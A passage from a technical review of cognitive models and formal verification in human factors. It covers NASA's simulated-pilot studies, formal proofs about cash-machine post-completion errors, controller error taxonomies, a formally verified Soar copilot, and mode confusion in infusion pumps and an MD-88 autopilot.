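NASA tried several of these tools on the same problems in a six-year project that NASA (2008) summarises. Five teams modelled airline pilots taxiing to the gate and flying an approach. A team from Rice University and the University of Illinois used ACT-R, and one from Micro Analysis & Design and Carnegie Mellon combined ACT-R with IMPRINT. San Jose State University used Air MIDAS. BBN Technologies used its own D-OMAR, which simulates crews whose members pursue several goals at once. A second Illinois team built A-SA, which combines SEEV with a model of how well the pilot understands the situation.

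For the taxiing problem, NASA had recorded crews in a flight simulator as they landed at Chicago O'Hare in poor visibility and followed a controller's directions to the gate. With ordinary displays, the crews made 12 major navigation errors in 54 trials. An experimental system with a moving map and a head-up display practically eliminated such errors. The teams received videotapes, descriptions of procedures, taxi speeds, conversations, workload measurements and NASA's own analysis of the errors. They then tried to reproduce the errors made with ordinary displays.

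The Rice and Illinois team gave its simulated pilot five ways to choose a turn: guess, recall the clearance, turn towards the gate, turn to shorten the longer of the two distances to the gate (ahead or sideways), or work it out from a map. Using layouts of nine US airports, the team calculated that turning towards the gate is right 80.7 per cent of the time and shortening the longer distance about 93 per cent. With 4.2 seconds left, the simulated pilot chose each of these two methods about half the time, which gives an error rate of 1 − (0.5 × 0.807 + 0.5 × 0.93), or about 13 per cent. The modelling also suggested that O'Hare is difficult because its taxi routes differ systematically from those at other airports, so habits that work elsewhere fail there.

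In the other ACT-R model, errors came from memory. The pilot missed a turn if it failed to recall it, and took the wrong taxiway if it recalled a similar turn instead. The San Jose team varied how much its pilots could hold in mind (5 or 10 items) and how fast they lost it (12 or 24 seconds), and had tasks drop out of the queue when it was crowded. A-SA scored its pilot's understanding of the situation from 0 to 1 and used the score as the probability that the pilot would recognise the correct turn.

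In D-OMAR, a captain who got no prompt from the first officer could act on habit, on a guess about the shortest way to the gate, or on a correct or incorrect memory of the directions. When the BBN team kept the first officer too busy to give the prompt, the captain sometimes followed habit and turned away from the correct concourse. *Human Performance Models of Pilot Behavior* (Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, 2005) reports that the modellers went back to the recordings of real crews and found support for this explanation.

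So forgetting and habit can both produce a wrong turn, and the simulations alone cannot show which one misled a given crew. The teams also knew beforehand what errors to look for. Leiden and Best, who worked for one of the participating companies, say that modellers nearly always have to set up the conditions for an error, because routine checks, such as reading a clearance back to the controller, catch ordinary mistakes. Modellers can often only guess how frequently those conditions occur, so they cannot put much trust in the resulting error rates.

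### Where pilots look on an approach

The approach problem was a better test because NASA had tracked the pilots' eyes. The pilots flew simulated approaches to Santa Barbara, some with a synthetic vision display. This display draws the terrain ahead in three dimensions in any weather and repeats the speed, altitude and other readings from the standard displays. In some runs the runway changed late, the cloud never cleared, or the instruments did not match the view outside. Besides the eye-tracking data, the teams received videotapes, a task analysis, and records of communications and control-panel actions.

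Leiden and Best collected the results. The percentages below are r-squared values, the share of the variation in looking that the model accounts for.

| Model | How the simulated pilot's scan works | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R (Rice, Illinois) | From a task analysis, tuned on one flight segment with synthetic vision | 68 to 93% in three other comparisons |
| ACT-R with IMPRINT | Learned during the run from which looks proved useful | 69, 82 and 86% for individual pilots |
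| Air MIDAS | Based on the recorded eye movements | 31 to 77% in three scenarios |
| D-OMAR | Regular scans, with intervals tuned to the recordings | No figure |
| A-SA | SEEV | 36 to 64% on NASA's data, 70 to 86% on data from Illinois |

The table cannot be used to rank the models, because the teams compared different flight segments, and some counted looks while others measured looking time. NASA's comparison data also came from only three pilots. They spent 19, 34 and 49 per cent of the time looking at the synthetic vision display in the last stage before the decision to land or go around, on a routine approach in cloud. D-OMAR predicted 28 per cent, which is reasonable for the group but 21 percentage points too low for one pilot.

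Air MIDAS took its scan from the same eye-tracking study it was compared with, so some agreement was inevitable and a good fit is weak evidence for the model. Even so, it explained only 31 per cent of the variation when the runway changed late. The first ACT-R team tested its model more strictly, tuning it once and then leaving it unchanged. That model predicted how often pilots looked at each display better than it predicted the order in which they looked. In one segment with synthetic vision, it explained 42 per cent of the variation in how pilots moved between displays.

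The strongest support for SEEV comes from the Illinois data. Foyle and colleagues report that the model explained an average of 85 per cent of the variation in scanning for eight pilots, and that including effort did not improve the fit. The pilots whose scanning departed most from the model also kept to the flight path less accurately and noticed fewer hazards. This suggests the model describes both typical and good scanning.

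In the ACT-R and IMPRINT model, the simulated pilot first chose at random between the standard displays and the new synthetic vision display. If a few early choices happened to favour one of them, it became easier to use, because the next reading was often on the same screen, and the pilot ended up getting nearly all routine readings from it. That could explain why some real pilots relied on synthetic vision and others ignored it. But NASA intended that pilots would not use synthetic vision to command the aircraft. The San Jose team built that rule into Air MIDAS and concluded that synthetic vision would not harm safety, although it caused small delays during the approach. That conclusion is much less reassuring if real pilots break the rule, as simulated pilots could in the other teams' models.

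These models took a lot of work to build. The four teams that needed a simulated aircraft and cockpit spent about 25 to 70 per cent of their development time on it. Leiden and Best conclude that such models are better for comparing cockpits than for showing whether a cockpit is good enough. Similarly, the telephone company's workstation study got the comparison right but many individual call times wrong.

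NASA later used MIDAS to model landings on closely spaced parallel runways, and had a set of validated models in 2013. More recently, researchers have been trying to reduce the work of writing rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn ordinary language into Soar rules, with a puzzle about measuring water in two jugs as its case study. Rules for the puzzle can be checked against a correct answer, but rules for a simulated pilot must also reproduce pilots' mistakes. Theorists also still borrow from Soar. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (2026) redescribes Soar's impasses and chunking as changes to a graph.

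### The dispute over folk models

Nobody can directly observe workload or the situation awareness that A-SA scores. Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In A-SA, the score decays with a time constant of 60 seconds when nothing happens and 5 seconds when something irrelevant distracts the pilot. If the decay is exponential, a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.85 after ten seconds in which nothing happens and to 0.14 after ten seconds of distraction. It is unclear whether the score measures anything in a pilot's head.

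Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors researchers too easily adopt folk models, which are everyday explanations presented as scientific ones. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop monitoring automation because they trust it too much. They objected that such a term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence can count against it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. If an investigator says that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the warning, the explanation adds nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

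Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also insisted that the three are distinct from performance, so using them to explain performance is not circular. For example, an experimenter can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are. This measures awareness separately from performance, since a pilot may know where they are and still fly badly, or not know and fly well by luck.

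Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, answered critics who had again called these concepts invalid. They cite Endsley's own review of 243 studies, in which 89 per cent of those with objective measures found that situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. A review by Bakdash and colleagues found a weak link between awareness and performance, but Endsley and Sasangohar object that it ignored which aspects of awareness should matter for which aspects of performance.

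The objection that no evidence could count against the concept is wrong, because the studies that found a correlation of 0.46 could have found none. But awareness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² ≈ 0.21), so a good score is weak evidence that an operator is safe. Awareness is useful in an operator model if including it improves the predictions. NASA's approach data could not show whether it does, because the comparison tested only the half of A-SA that predicts where pilots look.

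### What a simulated pilot can miss

Foyle and colleagues argue that simulation helps to reveal rare errors because a computer can run many more flights than pilots can. But if a fatal combination of events occurs once in a million approaches, a million random runs would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would require about three million runs. The Rice and Illinois model ran in real time, linked to a commercial flight simulator. An approach lasted about twelve minutes, so three million would take one computer about 68 years.

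Faster models and more computers shorten the wait, but random runs cannot prove the accident impossible. The runs help estimate its probability only if the simulation produces the dangerous combination as often as the real world does.

Searching every state of a full architecture is not a practical alternative. In ACT-R, for example, a chunk's activation is a continuous value that depends on every past use of the chunk, so the number of states has no obvious limit. Some researchers have instead translated small sets of Soar rules for a model checker.

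Others keep the simulation and use formal methods only to check variations of it. Houser, Ma and colleagues proposed such a method for air traffic in *A Formal Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Human Taskload* (2015) and extended it in *Using Formal Methods to Reason About Taskload and Resource Conflicts* (2018). The analyst first simulates a traffic scenario. A model checker then searches variations of that scenario for moments when a person has too much to do or when two tasks need the same resource. Suppose that in the simulation a controller finishes with one aircraft ten seconds before the next one calls. If the formal model lets each event shift by up to fifteen seconds, the checker will also cover cases in which the second aircraft calls before the controller has finished with the first.

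Taskload is the amount of work the situation demands. Analysts can count it without deciding what the controller experiences, so this use of the method avoids most of the dispute over folk models. The search is exhaustive only within the region the analyst allows around the simulated scenario. If the scenario is a quiet afternoon, the search may miss a dangerous evening rush.

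## 1989 to 2021: cognitive rules small enough to verify

Early British cash machines paid out the money before returning the card, and customers sometimes took the money and left the card behind. To prove that returning the card first prevents this mistake, an analyst needs a model of the customer with enough psychology to exclude pointless behaviour, but not so much that a proof becomes impossible. A full cognitive architecture has too many states for such a proof. If the model instead lets the customer do anything, the customer can insert the card and walk away at once, so both designs fail the check, although one is clearly better.

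Richard Young, Thomas Green and Tony Simon proposed Programmable User Models in 1989. An interface designer would program a simulated user, built on a cognitive architecture with human limits, to operate the interface. If the designer had to give the simulated user a lot of knowledge that real people were unlikely to have before it could complete a task, real people would probably struggle with that task.

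Ann Blandford, Richard Butterworth, Paul Curzon and Rimvydas Rukšėnas later worked on versions written in mathematical logic. *Justifying Usability Design Rules Based on a Formal Cognitive Model* (Curzon and Blandford, 2005) leaves out most of what Soar and ACT-R contain. Its simulated person has goals and some knowledge of the task, but the model does not include memory decay or reaction times. The rules describe what a person might plausibly do next, without ranking the possibilities by likelihood.

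### The rules

At each decision, the simulated person goes through these rules in order and follows the first that applies:

1. If the interaction is over, do nothing more.
2. If already committed to an action, perform it.
3. If the whole task is done, stop.
4. Otherwise, do any one of the things that the situation allows:
   - stop, if the main goal is met
   - react to a prompt, such as a flashing light beside a coin slot
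   - do something planned in advance, such as choosing a destination, if there seems to be an opportunity
   - give up, if none of these is possible.

The commitment rule represents the short delay between deciding and moving. Once the brain has sent the signal to press a button, the person can't cancel it, even after noticing that it is now the wrong button.

The planned actions come from knowing the task. Someone who wants a train ticket knows before seeing the machine that it will need a destination and some money, though not in which order. After choosing the destination, the simulated person crosses it off a mental list. If the machine did not register the choice because it was not ready, the person falsely believes that this step is done.

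The rules also distinguish the goal from the task. When a person uses a cash machine, the goal is to get cash, but the task also includes restoring what the interaction disturbed, which here means getting the card back. Curzon and Blandford use the term "interaction invariant" for the condition that the person has to restore.

### Leaving the card behind

The two cash machines behave differently with these rules. The table covers the steps after the customer has inserted the card, entered the PIN and chosen an amount, on the assumption that the screen gives clear instructions.

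| Machine | Latest event | Has the cash (goal) | Has the card (invariant) | What the customer may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash first | Customer chooses an amount | no | no | follow the instruction to wait |
| Cash first | Customer takes the cash | yes | no | take the card, or leave |
| Cash first | Customer takes the card | yes | yes | leave |
| Card first | Customer chooses an amount | no | no | follow the instruction to wait |
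| Card first | Customer takes the card | no | yes | wait for the cash and take it |
| Card first | Customer takes the cash | yes | yes | leave |

The mistake is possible in the second row. The customer has the cash, so the main goal is met and the customer may stop, but the card is still in the machine. Psychologists call forgetting a step that remains after the main goal is met a post-completion error. Another example is leaving the original in a photocopier. The error in the model results from the simulated customer's general tendency to stop when the goal is met and from the machine dispensing the cash before it returns the card, not from a specific rule for forgetting the card.

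In this model, making the machine beep until the customer takes the card does not prevent the customer from leaving without it. The beep gives the customer another thing to do, but leaving remains an option, and the model does not rank one above the other. Returning the card before the cash does work, because the customer has no cash until the card is back. British cash machines now use this order.

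### What the proof covers

Curzon and Blandford proved a general theorem about this remedy. It applies to any machine and any task, so the proof does not need to mention cash or cards. In simplified notation, let Goal(t) mean that the goal is met at time t, Restored(t) that the invariant holds, and Stops(t) that the person stops at that moment because the goal is met. A post-completion error occurs if, at some time t before the end of the interaction,

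Stops(t) ∧ ¬Restored(t)

The design rule requires that at every time t up to the end,

Goal(t) ⇒ Restored(t)

Suppose a machine follows the design rule and someone makes the error anyway, at time t. The person stopped because the goal was met, so Goal(t) is true. The design rule then makes Restored(t) true, but the error requires it to be false. This contradiction means the error cannot happen. Curzon and Blandford checked the proof with HOL, a proof assistant. They acknowledge that the theorem is simple enough to prove by hand and present it as a demonstration of the method.

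They also proved a version about the machine, because its designer cannot directly control what a customer holds. This version requires that, from the moment the machine releases the cash until the interaction ends, the machine keeps nothing that belongs to the customer. It needs two assumptions to connect the machine's records with the customer's situation.

One assumption is that whenever the machine's records show everything has been returned, the customer has it all. A machine that records a card as returned when it pushes the card out of the slot would break this assumption, since the customer may not have taken the card yet. The machine has to hold back the cash until the customer removes the card. The other assumption is that the customer cannot reach the goal without the machine. If a friend lends the customer the money while the card is still inside, the customer may leave without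 the card.

The theorem excludes only errors caused by stopping when the goal is met. A customer who walks away from a card-first machine to answer a phone call can still lose the card. The theorem also does not show that the machine is useful. A machine that never pays out satisfies the design rule because nobody reaches the goal. A card-first machine that returns the card and then counts the notes for ten seconds behind a blank screen also satisfies it, although customers may see nothing to do, give up and leave without their money. To exclude such designs, the analyst also has to prove that the person always completes the task. Curzon and Blandford had done this in earlier work, but they warn that such a proof may be impossible for complex systems.

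### Other mistakes from the same rules

Curzon and Blandford checked their rules against eight kinds of wrong action, such as repeating a step, doing it too early or leaving it out, and found that the rules could produce some form of each. They had not thought of all these mistakes when they wrote the rules, which is some evidence that the rules capture more than a few known examples.

The commitment rule produces one of the less obvious mistakes. A touch-screen ticket machine might replace the off-peak travelcard with a peak one when the peak period begins. If the label changes just after a passenger decides to press "off-peak", the passenger presses "peak" and buys the wrong ticket, even though they may have known exactly what the screen showed. Curzon and Blandford cite earlier work that identified this problem in cash machines, email programs and an air traffic control system. The remedy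 is to change what a button does only in response to the operator.

When people cross steps off a mental list, one mistake can lead to another. A passenger who chooses a destination before the machine can accept it may believe the step is done and fail to choose again when the machine requires a destination. Some flight-booking websites can cause a similar omission by discarding both airports when no route connects them. A traveller who gets no prompt may not enter them again.

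Curzon and Blandford also used the rules to settle an apparent conflict between two popular pieces of design advice: make only the correct action possible, and let people do things in any order. Either approach works for information that a passenger arrives ready to give. The machine can accept the destination and ticket type in any order, or it can hide each choice until it is ready to accept it. But the machine has to give out the ticket last or together with the change, because a passenger who already has the ticket may leave without the change.

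The rules can also cause false alarms. They set no limit on how long an action takes, so the simulated person can always be too slow for a machine that resets after a minute. Curzon and Blandford consider this too restrictive. Where a deadline matters, the analyst has to add the assumption that people meet it.

### Adding salience and mental load

In practice most customers take their card, even from a cash-first machine. In 1997 Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair argued that people make post-completion errors, forgetting the last step, when their working memory is heavily loaded, and their laboratory experiments supported this. The basic rules don't take working memory load into account, so they allow the error at any time.

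Rukšėnas, Jonathan Back, Curzon and Blandford later added rules for salience, which is how strongly a cue draws attention to an action. A cue can be sensory, such as a flashing light, or procedural, arising from the sequence of steps, as when entering a dose leads naturally to confirming it. Mental load can weaken these cues, so a prompt that works on a quiet shift may fail when the operator is also doing calculations.

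They tested the rules on a laboratory task in which people dispatched fire engines. They modelled the interface, checked which errors the rules allowed, and compared these with the errors people had made. They then used the differences to revise the rules. If the revised rules match the same experiments, that is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. The comparison mainly tests which errors are possible, because the rules do not give how often each error occurs.

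In a position paper in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Formal Methods in Human-Machine Interaction (Formal H)* (Bolton, Degani and Palanque, 2012), Paolo Masci, Rukšėnas and colleagues describe this work alongside a similar study of an infusion pump. In the pump study, they looked for errors caused by mismatches between the device and the way people think, and again compared the results with experimental data.

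Salience makes the model more realistic, but it also makes a proof depend more on psychological assumptions. The basic rules allow the customer to leave despite a beep. If an analyst adds a rule that people always follow a strong enough cue, the checker may report that a loud beep makes the cash-first machine safe. If that rule is wrong, the checker will miss a mistake that it would have found with the basic rules alone.

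### Information outside the operator's head

Operators also rely on displays, notes and colleagues. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins called this distributed cognition, because the thinking is shared among people and objects. Masci and colleagues used the idea to analyse how information moves through a whole organisation. As a case study, they modelled the London Ambulance Service in PVS, a theorem prover. In such a control room, an analyst might ask whether the person who chooses an ambulance can always see which crews are free. If not, that person may send the wrong crew without making a slip.

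Harrison, Campos and colleagues applied a similar idea to single devices in *Modelling information resources and their salience in medical device design*. Their model lists the information that should guide the operator, such as a message or a visible control, so the analyst can concentrate on plausible interactions. This removes some of the false alarms produced by a model in which the operator may press anything, but the result then depends on whether nurses notice and use the listed information.

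### Tracing a controller's failure to a stage

An air traffic controller has many jobs in progress at once. Researchers at the University of Queensland developed the Operator Choice Model for such work. In *Simulation of Air Traffic Controllers' Behaviour Using the Operator Choice Model*, Wicks, Connelly and colleagues say the model covers complex tasks whose concurrent activities depend on one another.

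The model divides the controller's work into a repeated cycle of scanning, classifying, deciding and acting. The controller looks at a pair of aircraft, judges whether they will come too close, decides what to do about it, and gives an instruction. If two aircraft end up too close, the analyst can look for the stage that failed:

- Scan: the controller never looked at the pair.
- Classify: the controller looked but kept judging the pair to be safe.
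- Decide: the controller recognised the conflict but put off dealing with it for too long.
- Act: the controller chose the right instruction but gave a different one.

Errors at different stages need different remedies. An alert that draws attention to the pair of aircraft may help a controller who never looked at them, but it does little for one who chose the right instruction and gave it to the wrong aircraft.

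In 2005 Antonio Cerone, Peter Lindsay and Simon Connelly used model checking to test whether such a list of failures was complete. They wrote each failure in temporal logic as a pattern of behaviour over time. For example, a scanning failure means that the controller never looks at the pair before it is too late. They then checked whether every failed run of the controller model fitted at least one pattern. Not every run did, and the check revealed a further pattern that analysts of the group's simulator experiments appeared to have overlooked. This shows only that the model can fail in this way, so the group would need to check the recordings to learn whether controllers do.

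### A copilot written in Soar

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used a cognitive architecture for a different purpose, to write an artificial copilot as a set of Soar rules. They translated the rules automatically for nuXmv, a symbolic model checker. The copilot assists a human pilot who flies passengers short distances within a city and makes every final decision.

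They tested the copilot in two emergencies. In one, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The copilot detects that GPS disagrees with two other sensors, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, and calculates the position without GPS. It then warns the pilot, who can accept or reject the diagnosis. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot notices it and calls off the landing. The copilot then suggests the best alternative site and gives the reasons for choosing it, and the pilot can accept that site or ask for others.

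In one of the two parts of the verification, Bhattacharyya and colleagues modeled the whole team, representing the copilot and the pilot only by guarantees about how each responds. They proved nine properties from these guarantees. For example, if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the copilot must keep using that sensor.

The other part checked whether the copilot's Soar rules kept its promises. The team ran 24 queries for the GPS emergency and 26 for the blocked pad. One of them, slightly abbreviated, was

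(new sensor = none) U (pilot agrees ∧ sensor error over limit)

where U means "until". The copilot must not switch sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the second condition to come true eventually. Since the formula held, the checked model cannot include a pilot who keeps rejecting the diagnosis. The team model covers that case, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the two models do not match exactly.

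They also had to restrict the inputs. Without limits based on a flight simulator, the checker produced paths on which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and others on which a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot could diagnose it. The first is clearly a false alarm. An intermittent fault seems possible in a real sensor, so excluding it may hide a genuine problem.

The project recorded nine errors from the verification and simulation. Five were in the copilot's design, two were in the translation, and two were in the requirements for the copilot and the pilot. One design error let the throttle exceed its maximum of 1.0 because the rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself. In another, the copilot recommended switching to a different sensor without checking that it was reliable.

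One of the translation errors shows how a proof can mislead. The translator declared some variables as whole numbers when they should have allowed fractions, so properties that should have failed passed. The researchers noticed the error because the properties passed immediately.

### Verifying a copilot and verifying a person

The Soar rules are the copilot's actual program, so a proof about them also applies to the copilot if the translation is correct and the inputs are realistic. The researchers used Soar as a programming language, so the proof does not depend on whether people think as Soar's theory supposes. In a model of a human pilot, the same rules would be a hypothesis about the pilot, and a proof would apply to the pilot only as far as the hypothesis was accurate.

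Bhattacharyya and colleagues treated their human pilot differently from their copilot. The pilot's main "requirement" (their quotation marks) is to respond at the next time step to every warning of an unreliable sensor, by agreeing or disagreeing. They note that nobody can really impose requirements on a person, but simulator trials can test them and a display can enforce some, for example by disabling the "abort landing" button except during a landing. They left late responses, and pilots too busy to respond, for later work. These cases may matter most to safety, because a sensor is likely to fail in the same difficult conditions that keep the pilot busy.

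The copilot was also simpler than Soar allows. The translator supported only two levels of priority among rules, and the researchers left learning agents to future work. A copilot that kept learning after the check could acquire an unverified rule.

### The price of knowing the cause

When a proof fails for a model like Curzon and Blandford's, the analyst learns which actions and which rule led to the mistake. In the cash machine example, knowing the rule explains why a warning message is not enough to prevent the mistake but changing the order of the steps is. A checker that lets the operator press anything could also find the lost card, but it would not distinguish walking away with the cash from walking away before entering the PIN.

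Curzon and Blandford say that formal verification is time-consuming and needs mathematical skill that usability specialists may not have. They reduce the work by writing the psychological rules once for all machines and proving a design rule once for all tasks. A designer can then apply the rule, for example by making the machine return the card first, without reading the proof. For a new device with its own hazards, someone still has to describe the machine, the operator's goals and the available cues, and then interpret every failed proof.

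The psychological assumptions are also open to dispute, though less so than those in a full cognitive architecture. Curzon and Blandford do not have to choose between ACT-R's and EPIC's explanations of why people struggle with two tasks at once, because their rules do not cover multitasking. The stopping rule can also be tested, since it predicts that people will leave more cards in machines that give the cash first than in machines that return the card first. Rules about salience and load need finer judgements, such as how much doing a calculation reduces the salience of a flashing light, and the results of experiments on one task may not apply to another.

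## 1995 to 2017: mode confusion and the operator's beliefs about the machine

A pilot can follow a climb procedure correctly and still fly through the assigned altitude if the autopilot is not in the mode the pilot thinks it is in. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves or what its controls do. Curzon and Blandford modeled customers who could wrongly believe they had finished a step, but they did not model customers' beliefs about how the machine worked. To find errors like the pilot's, called mode confusion, an analyst has to describe the operator's beliefs about how the machine works, or at least find the features of the machine that make false beliefs likely.

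Psychologists drew attention to mode confusion in the 1990s, when they studied airline pilots in highly automated cockpits. A 1995 article by Nadine Sarter and David Woods includes the question "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?" in its title. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists similar questions that pilots ask, such as "What will it do next?" Bolton and colleagues attribute mode confusion mainly to interfaces that give too little feedback about what the automation is doing and to operators who don't understand how the automation works.

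### The climb that did not stop

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer reported five cases from the study in which crews missed their assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) retells one of these cases in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. Just above 4,000 feet the captain pressed a button that changed how the autopilot controlled the climb. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the climb rate up to about 4,000 feet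 per minute. The autopilot stopped levelling off, and with capture disarmed it would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, which could have put a real aircraft in airspace assigned to another aircraft.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the aircraft could now miss its target altitude was that the word ALT had disappeared from one window of a display. The captain had no chance to react, since even the fastest reaction in the Model Human Processor takes slightly more than a tenth of a second.

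### Design features that invite confusion

Nancy Leveson and colleagues looked for the causes of such confusion in the machine's design. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Leveson, give the original list of six features:

- ambiguous interfaces, for example a display that can mean two things
- inconsistent behaviour, for example a button that has different effects in similar situations
- indirect mode changes, which the machine makes without a command from the operator
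- lack of appropriate feedback
- limits on the operator's authority, for example when the machine overrides a command
- unintended side effects, for example when a command also cancels an earlier one.

The MD-88 case involved an indirect mode change with poor feedback, and the captain's adjustment of the climb rate cancelled the levelling-off as a side effect.

Rodriguez and colleagues searched for the same features in a flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. They based their example on the MD-11 pilot's guide but invented many of the details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. In the example, the computer guides the aircraft down a planned path. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit begins, the computer levels it off until its speed is three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent.

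The pilot gives no command for either change, and the panel that displays the current mode does not change. A "speed limit exceeded" message appears on another screen, but nothing there indicates that the descent has stopped. The analysts suggested announcing when the descent stops and when it resumes. This would not remove the indirect mode change, but it might make confusion less likely.

They also found an inconsistency between two messages. If the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, "ADD DRAG" appears and the pilot has to apply the speed brakes. If it is more than five knots too slow, "REDUCE DRAG" appears, but the pilot need not do anything, because the computer will add thrust when the speed falls to ten knots below the target. A pilot who has learned to ignore "REDUCE DRAG" may also ignore "ADD DRAG".

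Leveson's group still works on mode confusion. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023), Bishop, Harrington and colleagues adapted a general hazard analysis method to look for its sources.

### Checking the interface alone

A model checker can search for some of these features without any model of the operator's beliefs. Campos and Harrison (2011), in *Modelling and analysing the interactive behaviour of an infusion pump*, modelled the Alaris GP, a hospital pump, from its manual and a simulation. They wanted to help hospitals compare pumps before buying them, because hospitals cannot tell from manuals and short trials how small differences in design affect safety.

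Their model has three layers. The inner layer describes the pumping, and the analyst can reuse it for other pumps. The middle layer describes the Alaris screens and keys. The outer layer describes what the nurse is trying to do, such as enter the prescribed volume. The full model had about 1.3 billion reachable states, even after the researchers reduced the range of volumes and rates. Each property took about 20 minutes to check.

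One of the checks concerns whether a nurse can tell from the top line of the screen that the pump is delivering the drug. When the pump has delivered the programmed volume, it continues in a mode called KVO ("keep vein open"). The top line should therefore read "infusing" or "KVO" exactly when the pump is running. Harrison, Campos and Masci, in *Reusing models and properties in the analysis of similar interactive devices*, wrote this as a temporal-logic property, which in simplified form is

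AG (pump on ⇒ (top line ∈ {infusing, KVO} ⇔ pump is infusing))

where ⇔ means "exactly when". The property is false. The pump can keep infusing while the nurse clears the volume total, changes the volume to be infused or looks through the options, and the top line then shows something else. The same top lines can also appear when the pump is on hold, so a nurse who returns to the bedside and reads only that line may not know whether the patient is receiving the drug.

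When such a property fails, Harrison and colleagues study the counterexample, add an exception and check again until the property holds. The exceptions then describe when the display is ambiguous. Experts in human factors or nursing still have to judge whether the ambiguity matters, because the pump's small screen is needed for other things too. A competing pump made by B. Braun was simpler in this respect.

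The same researchers use standard templates for other checks. One template tests whether a nurse can undo a slip. If the nurse presses "up" once and then "down" once, the infusion rate should return to its earlier value. A pump could fail this test at its maximum rate, where "up" has no effect but "down" still lowers the rate.

Other researchers have searched for modes and their problems in similar ways. *Automatic critiques of interface modes*, by Gow, Thimbleby and Cairns, describes an algorithm that identifies an interface's modes and helps designers find inconsistencies between them. Lüttgen and Carreno's *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (1999) covers work on a flight guidance system that was part of a NASA programme. CHI+MED's *Infusion pumps* reports that the project's tools found previously undetected interface defects in commercial medical devices used in American and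 European hospitals, and that some of these defects could lead a nurse to set up an infusion wrongly.

These checks work well for properties that every operator needs, such as a visible sign that the pump is running. They are less useful for deciding which indirect mode changes are dangerous. An autopilot that levels off at the selected altitude changes mode without a command, but pilots expect it to. When Leveson and Palmer modelled the MD-88 autopilot, they found, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, that to identify the error they needed a simple model of what the pilot expected as well as a model of the software.

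### Running the pilot's beliefs beside the autopilot

Rushby turned this idea into an automatic search. The analyst writes one state machine for the real system and another for the operator's mental model, then runs the two together on every possible sequence of events. If the two differ on something that matters, the sequence that led there could surprise the operator.

Rushby's model of the MD-88 autopilot leaves out speeds, altitudes and climb rates. It keeps only whether altitude capture is armed and which of four pitch modes the autopilot is in:

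- vertical speed: climb at a selected rate
- indicated airspeed: climb at whatever rate keeps the selected speed
- altitude capture (ALT CAP): level off smoothly near the selected altitude
- altitude hold: stay at the current altitude.

Two events happen without any action by the pilot. When the aircraft comes near the selected altitude and capture is armed, the autopilot enters ALT CAP and disarms capture. When the aircraft reaches that altitude, the autopilot enters altitude hold.

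In the pilot's simpler mental model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that limit or the pilot presses the capture button again. This model has no ALT CAP mode, but that alone does no harm, because a good mental model leaves out details the pilot does not need.

The two models agree if the following is true in every state:

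pilot expects a limit ⇔ (capture armed ∨ pitch mode = ALT CAP)

where ∨ means "or". The right-hand side covers both situations in which the real autopilot will level off. Rushby used a program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") to search all the states, and in 0.24 seconds it found this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a limit | Autopilot will level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
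| Start | vertical speed | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | ALT CAP | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes | no |

This sequence caught out the captain in the simulator. The mental model is still correct in the third row, although capture has already disarmed. The mental model fails only when the pilot changes the climb during the levelling-off. The same change a few seconds earlier would have caused no trouble.

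### Three attempts at a repair

Leveson and Palmer had proposed that capture should stay armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made this change, ran the search again, and found a new disagreement. If the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold on the way up, the changed autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it to be armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem when they examined their design by hand, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals.

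Rushby then assumed that altitude hold should only suspend capture, so that it becomes active again when the pilot resumes the climb. The next search found that if the pilot presses the capture button a second time to cancel capture when the autopilot is already in ALT CAP, capture disarms but the aircraft levels off anyway.

For simplicity, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. This time the search found no disagreement. It covered seven states: each of the other three pitch modes with capture armed or disarmed, plus ALT CAP with capture armed.

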